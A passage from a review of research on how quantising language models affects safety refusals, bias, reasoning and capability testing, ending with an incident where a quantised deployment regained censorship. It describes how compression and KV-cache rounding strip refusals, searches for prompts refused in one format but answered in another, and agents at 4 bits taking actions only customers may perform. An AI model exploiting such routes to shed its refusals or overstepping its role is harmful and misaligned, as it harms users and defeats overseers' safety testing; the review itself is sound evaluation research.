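| Qwen2.5 1.5B, AWQ | 84.1% → 59.5% | 91.8% → 75.5% | −13.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, GPTQ | 84.1% → 36.4% | 91.8% → 62.3% | −13.0 |
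| phi-2, GPTQ | 58.6% → 3.2% | 70.0% → 41.9% | +3.2 |

These versions' losses were still large by the judge's count, at 16 to 44 points. Kadadekar's summary lists judged changes of up to 57 points for AWQ.

The pattern matcher misses contractions such as "I can't" and refusals with unusual wording. It found refusals in 23.6% of Mistral 7B's answers at 8 bits, where the judge found 91.3%. Mistral's reported losses of 12 and 16 points therefore come from a detector that missed about three-quarters of the model's refusals. Kadadekar also flagged three GGUF versions at 2 or 3 bits, but by the judge's count, these lost 3.6, 3.7 and 8.4 points, all below the study's 10-point threshold.

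Kadadekar had Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 answers and reports that none of the flagged cases changed category. This offers limited reassurance, because the categories appear to depend on the pattern matcher's count, which a second judge can't change.

### What else changed between the versions

Banterhearts ran the baselines and all the GGUF versions in Ollama, but ran the AWQ and GPTQ versions in Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library for running models. For the two 7B models, the baseline was an 8-bit GGUF file rather than the 16-bit original.

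Banterhearts reports that the prompts were the same in every format. But Ollama normally applies the model's chat template, while with Transformers the tester's code has to apply it, and Banterhearts doesn't say whether the code did.

A difference of this kind could be large enough to matter. Llama 3.2 1B, which has the biggest losses in the table, also had the 23-point safety gap in *Technical Report 136*, the comparison of inference programs described earlier. That comparison used neither AWQ nor GPTQ.

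The quality scores are another warning sign. Llama 3.2 1B's score for word overlap with the reference answers rose by 26 points under AWQ and 27 under GPTQ. These scores come from ordinary tasks such as summarising and answering questions, and rounding weights to 4 bits rarely makes a model much better at those. A change in the prompt or program is a more natural explanation. Banterhearts attributes the rise to the model complying with harmful requests, which produces longer, more fluent text than refusing, but the quality tasks are separate from those requests.

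The AWQ and GPTQ figures combine the effects of 4-bit weights, a different program and possibly a different template, so nobody can tell how much of the loss each one caused. The GGUF results don't have this problem, because the whole series ran in Ollama.

Quantisation probably caused some of the loss. The AWQ and GPTQ versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B both ran in Transformers, and the judge's counts for them differ by 13 points. If the prompts were the same, at least one version must be more than 6 points away from what the original model would have scored in Transformers. Running the refusal test there at 16-bit would have shown whether quantisation contributed, and Kadadekar already had 16-bit versions of all six models in Hugging Face's format for a study of mechanisms.

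Kadadekar later made a comparison of this kind for the AWQ version of Qwen2.5 1.5B. *Quantization Details*, part of that model's documentation, describes a test in August 2026 that ran both versions in Transformers with the model's default template. The original refused 12 harmful requests, and the AWQ version refused the same 12. In the larger study, the AWQ version had lost 18% of the original's refusals by the judge's count. A model with that loss rate would still refuse all 12 about 9% of the time, and the 95% upper limit on the loss rate in the retest is 24%. The retest therefore suggests a smaller loss but can't establish one.

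In its *Deployment safety notice* for the GPTQ version of Qwen2.5 1.5B, Banterhearts reports that the refusal rate fell from 99% to 47%, but cautions that this doesn't prove the model unsafe. It attached the same warning to the GPTQ version of phi-2, whose refusal rate fell from 91% to 1%. In both cases, Banterhearts advises against deploying the model without a direct safety test.

### The case that refusal survives

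In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) found little damage from the same two methods. They tested nine instruction-tuned models from six families in FP16, 8-bit GPTQ and 4-bit AWQ, at six temperatures from 0 to 1. A panel of six models judged about 322,000 answers, roughly 2,000 from each of 161 configurations.

In seven of the nine models, the 4-bit version complied with harmful requests no more often than the original. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, the least safe model before quantisation, whose compliance rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Prasad and Pal conclude that ordinary quantisation usually leaves safety unchanged, and that 8-bit and 4-bit versions can be reasonable choices for strongly aligned models.

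They also tested whether quantisation and random sampling make each other's effects worse, and found little sign of it. Their index of the combined effect ranged from −0.195 to +0.045, where zero would mean that the two effects add up. Temperature was the bigger concern. At a temperature of 1, their measure of unstable decisions reached 53% for vulnerable models, even where the average compliance rate had changed only modestly.

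This is hard to reconcile with Kadadekar's results. All five of Kadadekar's AWQ models lost refusals, while at most two of Prasad and Pal's nine became less safe. The choice of models may explain part of the difference, but the change of program in Kadadekar's comparison seems the more likely cause.

The evidence consistently suggests that quantising weights to 8 bits generally has little effect on refusal. Kadadekar's 8-bit GGUF versions stayed within 2.6 points of their baselines, and Prasad and Pal found no general loss with 8-bit GPTQ.

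In theory, most refusals should also survive quantisation, because small logit shifts rarely change a token with a probability near 1. The prompts at risk are the borderline ones, and many of those are unstable even without quantisation. In *The Instability of Safety*, 14.3% of 876 prompts scored below 0.8 on a stability index when only the seed and temperature varied. Some refusals that disappear after quantisation would therefore also have disappeared if the tester had resampled the original model.

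Prasad and Pal's measure counts successful attacks, so a damaged model that produces nonsense instead of harmful instructions may look safer. Kadadekar didn't run formal equivalence tests, so the small GGUF changes show only that the study found no large loss.

### Quantising the KV cache

In the main experiments of *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) left the weights at 16 bits and rounded only the KV cache. This isolates the effect of rounding much better than Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ comparison does. They tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters on 1,894 prompts, including 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection. The WildGuard classifier labelled the answers and agreed closely with human graders.

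Their main measure is the share of the original model's refusals that turn into compliance. It excludes changes in the other direction, so it can rise even when the overall refusal rate stays the same. The table gives the AdvBench results at a bit width where each model had clearly lost refusals.

| Model | Bits in cache | Refusals lost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4 | 90.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 4 | 15.2% |
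| Mixtral 8x7B | 4 | 10.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 3 | 51.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 | 43.8% |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 3 | 19.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 58.1% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2 | 46.2% |

Qwen2.5 7B's refusals had already collapsed with the cache at 6 bits. At 3 bits, Llama 3.1 8B lost only 1.7% of its refusals and Gemma 2 lost 0.8%. The change was often sudden, and Gemma 2's loss rose from 0.8% to 91.8% when the cache went from 3 bits to 2.

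Xu and colleagues call the collapse silent because perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text, may not reveal it. That description fits Mistral 7B, whose perplexity rose by only 3% at 4 bits. But any quality check would have caught the collapse in Qwen, whose perplexity at 6 bits was 1,803 times its normal value and whose score on a test of following instructions fell from 69.5% to 16.8%. Some of the apparent compliance may also have been nonsense, since a classifier that chooses between refusal and compliance may count a garbled answer as compliance.

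When quantised to 2 bits, Yi-1.5 9B largely stopped distinguishing unsafe prompts from harmless ones. It complied with 54.9% of the unsafe prompts it had previously refused, and its refusal rate on harmless prompts rose from 2.0% to 85.2%.

Some 8-bit caches also reduced refusals. With a simulated 8-bit integer cache, Qwen2.5 7B lost only 0.2% of its refusals. In vLLM on NVIDIA hardware, it lost 7.1% with an FP8 format that has 3 fraction bits and 30.3% with one that has 2. Between 8 and 16, the numbers that can be represented are 1 apart in the first FP8 format and 2 apart in the second, while an 8-bit integer grid from −16 to 16 has steps of 0.125. Qwen's cache contains some unusually large values, so coarse rounding of these values may well be the cause. But vLLM may also have run the attention calculation itself in FP8, so the rounding of stored values may not be the whole explanation.

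Xu and colleagues put 512 to 8,192 tokens of filler in front of the prompts to test whether models lose more refusals when the text is longer, and found no systematic increase. Conversations with several turns did affect some models. At 4 bits, Qwen lost 75% of its refusals in such conversations, while Mistral 7B lost none.

### Searching for prompts on which two formats disagree

All these studies use fixed lists of prompts. A tester can also search automatically for inputs that a model refuses in one format and answers in another. Such searches have found disagreements in several open models, across 16-bit and 8-bit formats, and find many more than ordinary testing does.

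This is evidence that worst-case refusal behaviour does not transfer between formats, even when their average refusal rates are nearly the same. It matters most when an attacker can choose the input and try many times. But the search targets fragile inputs, so its results can't be used to estimate how often ordinary harmful requests get through.

### Why quantisation might weaken refusal

One proposed explanation is that rounding does more damage to the parts of a network involved in safety. Kadadekar selected the 5% of neurons in each layer whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. In the AWQ and GPTQ models, these neurons had 1.39 times as much quantisation error as the others, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, the ratio was about the same in the hidden-danger models as in the others (*p* = 0.979), so the extra error doesn't explain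 which models lost refusals while keeping their quality.

Three other tests also failed to pick out the hidden-danger models. Kadadekar measured changes in the model's uncertainty about its first token, in how well its confidence matched its accuracy, and in its "refusal direction", a pattern of internal activity linked to refusing. The refusal direction hardly moved. Its cosine similarity to the original, which is 1 for identical directions, stayed above 0.97 in every quantised model.

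The refusal direction is almost unchanged, which is odd for a model that has supposedly lost most of its refusals. A different prompt format could explain this if it caused much of the loss, but a model can also keep the direction and respond to it less strongly.

Banterhearts proposes that quantisation breaks up the model's standard refusal phrases. Models that lost more refusals also began their remaining refusals in more varied ways, with a correlation of −0.78 between the variety of openings and the change in the refusal rate. But this variety may accompany the loss without causing it. A changed template could also alter the wording, and a pattern matcher that searches for standard phrases will count fewer refusals when the wording varies. Kadadekar's screening score based on these features flagged all ten suspect cases, but Kadadekar chose the features and cut-offs using the same data.

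For the KV cache, Xu and colleagues blame outlier channels, the few positions in each stored vector whose values vary far more than the rest. Suppose one channel spans a range of 30 and another, which matters for refusal, spans 1.5. A 4-bit grid shared by both has 15 steps, each 2 wide. The whole second channel fits inside one step, so most of its information is lost. With its own grid, the second channel would have 15 steps of 0.1.

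The average squared rounding error grows with the square of the step. If *R* is the largest range of any channel and *R*ₛ the range of a channel that matters for safety, separate grids remove this share of the error:

$$1 - \frac{\overline{R_S^2}}{R^2}$$

The bar denotes an average over the safety channels. In the example, the share is 1 − (1.5/30)², or 99.75%. If the safety channels are the outliers, the share is close to zero and separate grids don't help.

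Xu and colleagues tested this idea by changing how the cache was rounded, which gives stronger evidence than a correlation. Rounding only the first layer of Qwen2.5 7B's cache to 3 bits removed 68.8% of its refusals. Keeping the first two layers at 16 bits, with the rest at 4, cut the loss of refusals from 90.3% to 1.9%. In Gemma 2 at 2 bits, giving each group of 64 channels its own rounding grid cut the loss from 92.0% to 2.7%. Rounding the keys (the part of the cache used to decide which earlier tokens are relevant) caused most of the damage in eight of nine models.

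These experiments show convincingly where the damage comes from. They are weaker evidence that rounding harms safety in particular, because repairing a model that can barely predict text will also restore its refusals. Xu and colleagues estimate that safety features are 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable than the rest of the representation, but this assumes that those features account for very little of the model's internal activity.

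Some predictions also failed. In the most sensitive layer of Llama 3.1 8B, separate grids removed 70% of the loss, yet using groups of 64 throughout the model increased the loss by 46%. Xu and colleagues attribute this to damage spread over many layers, but only 3 of the model's 32 layers were sensitive by their own threshold. For Mistral 7B, separate grids removed 77% of the loss in one layer, but groups of 64 made no difference in the same comparison. In another test, at 4 bits, groups of 64 halved Mistral's loss.

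The remaining explanation is the calibration data, the sample text that methods such as AWQ and GPTQ use to estimate which errors matter most. Kadadekar used 128 samples of Wikipedia text for the AWQ version of Qwen2.5 1.5B and 128 of web text for the GPTQ version. Neither set was chosen to include refusals, so the methods were not set up to preserve them.

*Q-resafe* (2025) quantises models using different datasets, from ordinary instructions to directly harmful material, and measures how often they then comply with harmful requests. According to Xu and colleagues, it found a consistent loss of safety across 66 quantised versions. Some of the methods it covers also fine-tune the model during quantisation, so the dataset can change the model's behaviour as any further training would, separately from the effect of rounding.

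Missing safety examples in the calibration data can't fully explain the loss of refusals, because models also lost refusals under Xu and colleagues' basic cache rounding, which used no calibration text. Banterhearts suggests adding refusals to the calibration data for AWQ and GPTQ but hasn't tested it. A fair test would quantise one model twice by the same method, once with refusals in the calibration data and once without, and run both versions in the same program.

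### How the results fit together

Bit width explains part of the disagreement. The studies of 8-bit integer weights found little or no average loss, and GGUF versions with 4 or more bits also stayed close to their baselines. At 4 bits, results for other methods ranged from no measurable change to a doubling of harmful compliance in SmolLM3-3B. At 2 bits, both harmful answers and nonsense become more common, and testers need to count them separately.

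The measured change in refusals can depend more on the scoring method than on the bit width. The refusal rate of Llama 3.2 1B in 2-bit GGUF fell by 57 points according to Kadadekar's pattern matcher, but by 2 points according to the judge. The pattern matcher probably missed refusals with unusual wording, while the judge may sometimes have counted garbled text as a refusal, according to Banterhearts. Kharinaev and colleagues avoided both problems for four versions by using human graders and a separate category for nonsense.

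The size of the loss also depends on the prompts. On a broader set of 2,800 English prompts, Kharinaev and colleagues measured a loss of 0.6 points for Llama quantised with AWQ and 1.3 for Mistral quantised with 4-bit QUIP#. On their harder set, the same versions lost 3.6 and 5.3 points. Most models score near the top of the scale on easy prompts, so a modest weakening doesn't show.

Multiple-choice safety tests can miss an increase in unsafe answers. The abliterated Llama scored 73.9% on one such test, the same as the original, although the linguists had found five times as many unsafe answers from it. The test measures whether a model can identify what is dangerous, but a model that can do so may still comply with dangerous requests.

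Another limitation is that Kadadekar used only English prompts. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) describes a test in English, Korean and Arabic, which could reveal a loss confined to languages in which the model had less safety training.

There is little evidence on how model size affects the loss of refusals. In Xu and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5 7B collapsed with a 6-bit cache, while the 72-billion-parameter version collapsed at 2 bits, losing 98.4% of its refusals. Mistral Small 24B also tolerated a coarser cache than Mistral 7B. But two pairs are too few to establish a trend, and the larger models also differ from the smaller ones in their layers and outliers. Judging by SmolLM3-3B, a weak starting point may matter as much as size.

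Most of the models in these studies have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and all the named ones have open weights. They are a fair sample of what people run on their own computers, but not of the much larger commercial systems that most people use. The operators of those systems seldom disclose which number format they use.

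## Experiments on bias, open-ended answers and reasoning after quantisation

A quantised model can match the original's average score and still answer many questions differently. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) counted answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, which they called *flips*. They did not count changes from one wrong answer to another. Across six quantisation schemes and seven tests, average scores stayed within about 2 points of the 16-bit models, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

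The table below gives an example with 1,000 four-option questions. It uses the rates that Dutta and colleagues measured for Llama 2 70B at 4 bits on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In that test, 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones changed. The example assumes that the model starts with 600 right answers and that 21 of the 53 wrong answers that change become right.

| | Right at 4 bits | Wrong at 4 bits | Total |
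|---|---|---|---|
| Right at 16 bits | 570 | 30 | 600 |
| Wrong at 16 bits | 21 | 379 | 400 |
| Total | 591 | 409 | 1,000 |

The score fell only from 60.0% to 59.1%, although 51 answers changed between right and wrong. Another 32 changed from one wrong option to another, so the model changed 83 answers in total.

The random errors from quantisation correct enough wrong answers to offset many of the right ones they spoil, partly because a model's wrong answers tend to have a smaller lead over the next option. On MMLU, Llama 2 70B's first choice led its second by an average of 76 percentage points when it was right and 43 when it was wrong, so rounding changed wrong answers more easily. Somewhat more than a third of the wrong answers that changed became right by chance.

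This cancellation can happen only if the original model gives enough wrong answers. A model that refuses 990 of 1,000 harmful requests has only 10 failures that quantisation could correct. If quantisation switches 30 responses between refusal and compliance, at least 20 of the switches must be new failures, and the refusal rate will drop. An unchanged average is therefore more reassuring for a refusal rate near 100% than for a score of 60%.

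A flip rate also needs a baseline. Du and colleagues saw 19% of a small model's mathematics results change when the only change was from BF16 to FP16, so some of the flips after quantisation would probably have happened without it.

### Bias tests with an "unknown" option

BBQ, a widely used bias test, contains questions that can't be answered from the given text. For example, the text might mention an older and a younger person, and the question might be which of them is forgetful. The right answer is "unknown", and a model that picks the older person has relied on a stereotype.

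Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, gave 12,148 of these items to three models in BF16 and at 8, 6, 4 and 3 bits. Each version answered every item five times at a low temperature, for 911,100 answers in total. They then counted the items on which a model never chose the stereotype in BF16 but chose it at least once after quantisation. The last two columns show the rise in perplexity.

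| Model | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | Perplexity, 4 bits | Perplexity, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% | +10.5% | +83.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | +2.8% | +10.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% | +4.0% | +27.5% |

Rath and Maliakkal argue that ordinary quality checks miss these changes. Mistral at 4 bits is a fair example, because its perplexity rose only slightly while new stereotypes appeared on one item in 18. But most of the new stereotypes appear at 3 bits, where perplexity rose by 10 to 83%, which a developer would notice.

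The count covers only items that could get worse. On items where the original models already tended to choose the stereotype, the share of stereotyped answers fell from 95.8% to 70.6% at 3 bits. Overall, the share still rose, from 17.5% in BF16 to 24.2% at 3 bits.

Rath and Maliakkal conclude that compressed models fall back on stereotypes from their training data, but their averages suggest a simpler explanation, that the 3-bit models guessed more often. The share of "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%. Stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%, which leaves a rise from 6.1% to 12.7% in answers that pick the person who doesn't fit the stereotype. The extra guesses were therefore split almost equally between the two people and didn't favour the stereotype. Users would still see more stereotyped answers, but a remedy aimed at stereotypes might not address the cause.

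*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) looked for changes in bias in both directions. Its PostTrainingBiasBench combines 13 bias tests, nine with fixed options and four with open-ended answers. Hua, Lotfi and Chen ran it on ten models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and on five quantised versions of each, one at 8 bits and four at 4 bits.

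Quantisation significantly changed 11.4% of the average bias scores after correction for multiple comparisons, and the changed scores were as likely to improve as to worsen. Only about 2% changed at 8 bits, compared with 9 to 13% for the 4-bit methods. Even where the average did not change significantly, 13 to 14% of answers changed on BBQ and on a word-association test, and 21% changed in a set of multi-turn conversations.

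The 21% figure depends on Llama Guard 3, an AI classifier that labelled each open-ended answer as biased or not. Hua and colleagues checked its labels and found that, on some of the open-ended tests, only 40 to 55% of the changes it flagged were real. The fixed-option results don't have this problem because a program can read the chosen option directly.

Uncertain answers changed most, as the theory of logit gaps predicts. When the model had spread its probability widely, its answers changed 10 to 20% of the time, while confident answers changed less than 2% of the time on most tests. When Hua and colleagues trained models to be less certain before quantising them, more answers flipped. Larger models were no more stable than smaller ones, whereas Dutta and colleagues had found that larger models' answers usually flipped less often.

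The two studies used BBQ so differently that their results don't conflict. Rath and Maliakkal let the models write an answer, and the original models wrote "unknown" about three-quarters of the time. Hua and colleagues calculated the probability of each option's text, and "unknown" almost never scored highest. The flips they found on BBQ are therefore mostly switches between the two people in the question, and their test could hardly have detected a model becoming less likely to answer "unknown".

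The average can also stay level while biased answers increase for some groups and decrease for others. Across all the quantised models, biased answers on BBQ fell by 1.1% for short people and rose by 1.6% for men. Among the versions of Qwen2.5 14B, they fell by 10.3% and rose by 7%. Hua and colleagues mention differences of up to 33 points within a single model, but the two extremes they report, −14.1% and +18.6%, come from models of different sizes. These are also the largest changes among many comparisons, so chance probably accounts for part of them.

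*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* makes the stronger claim that quantisation consistently makes models less fair, but the results in its tables are more mixed. On one English stereotype test, where 50 is the ideal score, Llama 3.1 8B scored 65.1 before quantisation and between 64.3 and 66.1 under five quantisation methods. Qwen2.5 7B's overall score on another test improved under all five. None of these studies clearly shows a consistent loss of fairness at 8 or 4 bits.

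### Stereotypes in open answers

Multiple-choice tests could miss bias that appears only when a model writes freely. Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, reported that compressed models still refused harmful requests and picked the unbiased option in multiple-choice tests. However, they produced stereotypes in 24 to 27% of open answers. One prompt asks whether to enforce a strict schedule for workshops in Lisbon and Havana, and the model could generalise about the people there in its answer.

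The 24 to 27% range comes from versions of one model, Qwen3.6-27B, compressed to between 4 bits and 1. Without the rate for the uncompressed model, the range can't show that compression had any effect. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026), the paper behind the article, gives that rate in a fuller set of results. Each version answered 320 prompts in eight languages five times, and two AI judges, Claude and Gemini, decided whether each answer endorsed a stereotype. A separate test asked the model to continue a biased article. The table lists each version's size as the measured average number of bits per weight, because a "4-bit" file keeps some weights at higher precision.

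| Bits per weight | Stereotyped open answers, Claude | Stereotyped open answers, Gemini | Stereotyped article continuations, Claude | Harmful requests refused | "Unknown" on BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (original) | 29.5% | 27.1% | 7.8% | 99.3% | 95.9% |
| 5.2 | 30.5% | 26.3% | 9.0% | 99.5% | 95.4% |
| 2.8 | 31.9% | 28.8% | 10.3% | 98.4% | 95.9% |
| 1.1 | 31.3% | 25.4% | 29.8% | 98.8% | 88.1% |

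The original model therefore gave stereotyped answers about as often as the compressed ones. The same was true of a second model, Gemma-4-31B, whose rate was 31.0% at 16 bits and 32.3% at 4.9 bits, according to Claude. No compressed version of either model showed a clear rise of 3 points or more on these prompts.

Ferrara cautions that "it is not that increasing compression reliably makes a model more biased". The results depended on which model judged the answers. In an earlier round of scoring, a small judge model found stereotypes in 4.2% of answers at 4 bits, rising to 7.8% at 1 bit. Claude, scoring the same answers, found 23.8% and 26.6%, with no further rise below 2.8 bits. The article still ends by warning that a model can pass every test and reach users "measurably more biased". For these prompts, the 16-bit results don't support that comparison. They do support the criticism that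 refusal and multiple-choice tests reveal little about stereotypes in open-ended answers, which applies to the original model too.

Very low precision increased bias in the article test. In the 1.1-bit version, 29.8% of continuations endorsed the stereotype, nearly four times the original's rate, and Gemini's results also showed a large rise. This version is a separate low-bit build, so rounding may not be the only difference. Its multiple-choice score had also fallen by nearly 8 points, so the standard checks would have given some warning.

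Gemma at 2.2 bits fits Ferrara's argument better. It answered "unknown" on every BBQ item in one set of tests, yet the share of continuations that Claude graded as stereotyped rose from 28.2% to 45.1%. The rise was smaller under Gemini's grading, from 43.5% to 48.6%. About 23% of the 2.2-bit version's continuations were cut off at the length limit, and Claude graded 38.6% of the rest as stereotyped. A person who graded 80 continuations from the Qwen versions found stereotypes about as often as Claude did and less often than Gemini did.

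Letting the model reason before answering made more difference than moderate compression. It cut Qwen's stereotype rate from 29.9% to 17.1% at 8.5 bits, but barely changed Gemma's. A tester who evaluates Qwen with reasoning on would therefore underestimate the stereotype rate of a service that runs it with reasoning off.

### Longer reasoning and lower scores

Quantisation can also change how long a model reasons before it answers. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) compared several quantisation methods on reasoning models, using greedy decoding. The table gives scores on competition mathematics (AIME25, 30 problems), advanced science questions (GPQA, 100 questions) and everyday physical common sense (PIQA, 100 questions). The last column gives the average change in reasoning length over six tests.

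| Model and format | AIME25 | GPQA | PIQA | Reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, BF16 | 76.7% | 70% | 81% | |
| 4-bit AWQ | 80.0% | 63% | 79% | +8% |
| 3-bit GPTQ | 63.3% | 52% | 76% | +49% |
| 3-bit AWQ | 20.0% | 44% | 76% | +276% |
| Qwen3-30B, BF16 | 86.7% | 71% | 80% | |
| 4-bit AWQ | 83.3% | 72% | 78% | +14% |
| 3-bit AWQ | 73.3% | 64% | 78% | +33% |

A quantised model's longer outputs can cancel the time saved by quantisation. On one set of reasoning tasks, Qwen3-4B took 285 seconds in BF16 and 292 seconds at 4 bits, although the 4-bit version produced each token faster. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) found 4-bit weights nearly lossless for reasoning models and 3-bit weights risky. The quantisation method still matters at 4 bits, because plain rounding cut Qwen3-4B's AIME25 score to 50%.

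In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) examined what goes wrong in these longer answers. They gave 500 maths problems to a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. Quantising it to 3 bits with AWQ lowered its score from 85.6% to 47.0% and raised its average reasoning length from about 5,200 to 23,400 tokens.

They used GPT-5 to help sort the wrong answers, after checking its labels against human ones. In BF16, the model made 72 errors, and in 19 of them it reached the right answer but then abandoned it. At 3 bits it made 265 errors and abandoned the right answer in 139 of them. The paper's headline figure of 52% comes from this 3-bit case, which was the worst. Other errors also more than doubled, from 53 to 126, so the model's problems went beyond failing to stop at the right answer. In some of the 139, the model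 may have reached the right answer by luck, since a model that tries many answers will sometimes hit on the right one without recognising it.

The two versions differed most at words that open a new line of thought, such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and least at mathematical symbols. The original model was already uncertain at those words, so a small shift in the logits could start another round of checking. Lotfi and colleagues lowered the logits of 50 such words by a fixed amount. This raised the 3-bit model's score by up to 14 points and removed up to 58% of the errors in which it abandoned a right answer. The weights stayed the same, so the improvement is good evidence that hesitation caused many of the failures.

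At 2 bits, models often get stuck in loops. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026) separated loops that begin before the model has found any answer from loops that begin afterwards, and found that both became more common at 2 bits. When they raised Qwen3-32B's length limit on science questions from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, the 16-bit model's score improved but the 2-bit model's hardly changed, because the 2-bit model filled the extra length with repetition. A test with a short limit will therefore make the two versions look more alike than they are.

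### Different kinds of failure

Quantisation may change the kinds of reasoning errors a model makes even when its accuracy changes little. In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning*, Oladri, Varadaraju Priya and Wu (2026) sorted 30,000 answers from five models by type of reasoning error. No model lost more than 3.1 points of accuracy at 4 bits, but in Llama 3.2 3B, skipped steps rose from 44% to 78% of the errors. Early mistakes that carried through otherwise sound reasoning fell from 15.8% to almost none.

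The labels are too unreliable to establish that shift. An AI judge assigned them, and a second judge checked 36 of the labels for carried-through mistakes and agreed with none of them. In another of the paper's main results, right answers with incomplete reasoning fell from 29.9% to 13.6% in Llama 3.1 8B. Nearly all of that fall happened between FP32 and FP16, so 4-bit quantisation can't have caused it.

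Failures are more concrete and easier to count in studies of agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling other programs. In *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), one model at 3 bits failed mostly by using the same tool repeatedly, while another made mainly arithmetic errors at every precision. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) likewise found that the changes differed between coding models.

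*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) argues that quantisation makes a model's existing failures more frequent but doesn't create new ones. In a simulated telecoms help desk, agents sometimes tried to take actions that only the customer could perform. This happened more often at 4 bits, even where the overall score stayed level, but 8-bit weights made little difference. An agent that oversteps its role is a safety problem even if it finishes the task, so a tester needs to count these actions separately from the overall score.

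### Which way a capability test errs

Quantisation tends to reduce ability, so a dangerous-capability test of the full-precision model will usually overstate what a compressed version can do, which is safer than understating it.

Testing a compressed copy and releasing the original can underestimate the released model's ability. An outside group with limited hardware might do this when a model is too large to run in 16 bits. If it tested Qwen3-4B as a 3-bit AWQ file, it would measure 20% on AIME25, while the original scores 76.7%. A poor choice of quantisation method can hide nearly all of a model's ability. *STEPQuant* (2026) reports that when a model's stored internal state was rounded to 4 bits with a simple uniform grid, the model wrote almost to its limit of 65,536 tokens and solved almost none of the competition problems. A better 4-bit method preserved most of its accuracy.

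A degraded copy's score can understate what that copy can do. Lotfi and colleagues recovered up to 14 points by penalising a few words, without changing the weights. An attacker could do the same, so a tester should try such fixes before treating a low score as the limit of the copy's ability.

Quantisation tends to lower scores, but not always. In Lian and colleagues' tests, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus scored 55% on the science questions in BF16 and between 61% and 69% in all four 4-bit versions. Rounding is unlikely to have improved the model's knowledge of science, so the BF16 score may have been low because of chance or problems with the answer format. Either way, a tester who relied on it would have set the upper limit on the model's ability too low. Quantised models also solve some problems that the original model missed, as the table of flips shows, and even one success could matter for the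 gravest harms.

Models trained to forget dangerous knowledge may be a more systematic exception. This training may move the weights by less than a 4-bit rounding step, in which case rounding can return many of them to their old values and bring the knowledge back. Hua and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Zhang and others on this kind of failure.

Lower ability also doesn't guarantee lower risk, because an attacker needs the model to comply as well. Suppose the original complies with 2% of requests for help with an attack and gives usable help in 60% of those cases, so 1.2% of requests succeed. If a 4-bit version complies with 10% and gives usable help in 50% of those cases, 5% succeed. The original's refusal result would therefore understate the risk from the 4-bit version, even though its capability result would still be a safe overestimate.

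All the ability measurements in this section come from mathematics, science, programming and similar tasks. A search for studies comparing hazardous capabilities before and after quantisation found none. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) uses WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer attacks. It takes the option the model gives the highest probability as the answer, so a refusal can't hide the model's knowledge. Anyone could make a simple comparison by running the toolkit on a 16-bit model and a 4-bit copy.

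Such a test would probably underestimate the change, however. The 3-bit version of Qwen3-4B answered only 5 fewer of the 100 common-sense questions than the original, but solved 17 fewer of the 30 competition problems. To measure how far tests on a compressed copy underestimate the original's abilities, testers would need long tasks, such as breaking into a simulated network, and a token limit high enough for the original to finish them.

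## Incidents and audits in deployed systems

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the numerics and could change one setting at a time. In a deployed system the operator chooses them, and the public usually learns of a mismatch only when someone notices strange answers and writes about them. Such incidents prove that mismatches happen but don't show how often.

### Censorship that returned after quantisation

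In 2025 the AI search company Perplexity released R1-1776, a "decensored" version of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 refused to discuss subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Perplexity trained it further so that it would answer, then tested the new model on a fixed set of questions and found no political censorship.

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, searched the 70-billion-parameter version more widely for refused topics. Their program makes a model begin its reasoning with a phrase such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes", collects the topics the model then lists, and uses each one to look for more. It sends the model six requests about each topic and counts the topic as refused if the model declines at least three. The 8-bit version refused ten groups of politically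 sensitive topics, including human rights and the Chinese political system, none of which the BF16 version refused.

When the team asked about Tiananmen Square, the BF16 model described the protests and the crackdown, while the 8-bit model left its reasoning blank and declined to answer. The team had previously found blank reasoning in nearly every refusal by DeepSeek's own 70-billion-parameter model, so the 8-bit model seems to have regained the old behaviour, a more specific change than general damage from rounding.

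Perplexity evaluated the unquantised model during development, but one of its engineers confirmed that its production service gave customers the quantised version, which was censored. Perplexity had fixed this by 8 April 2025.

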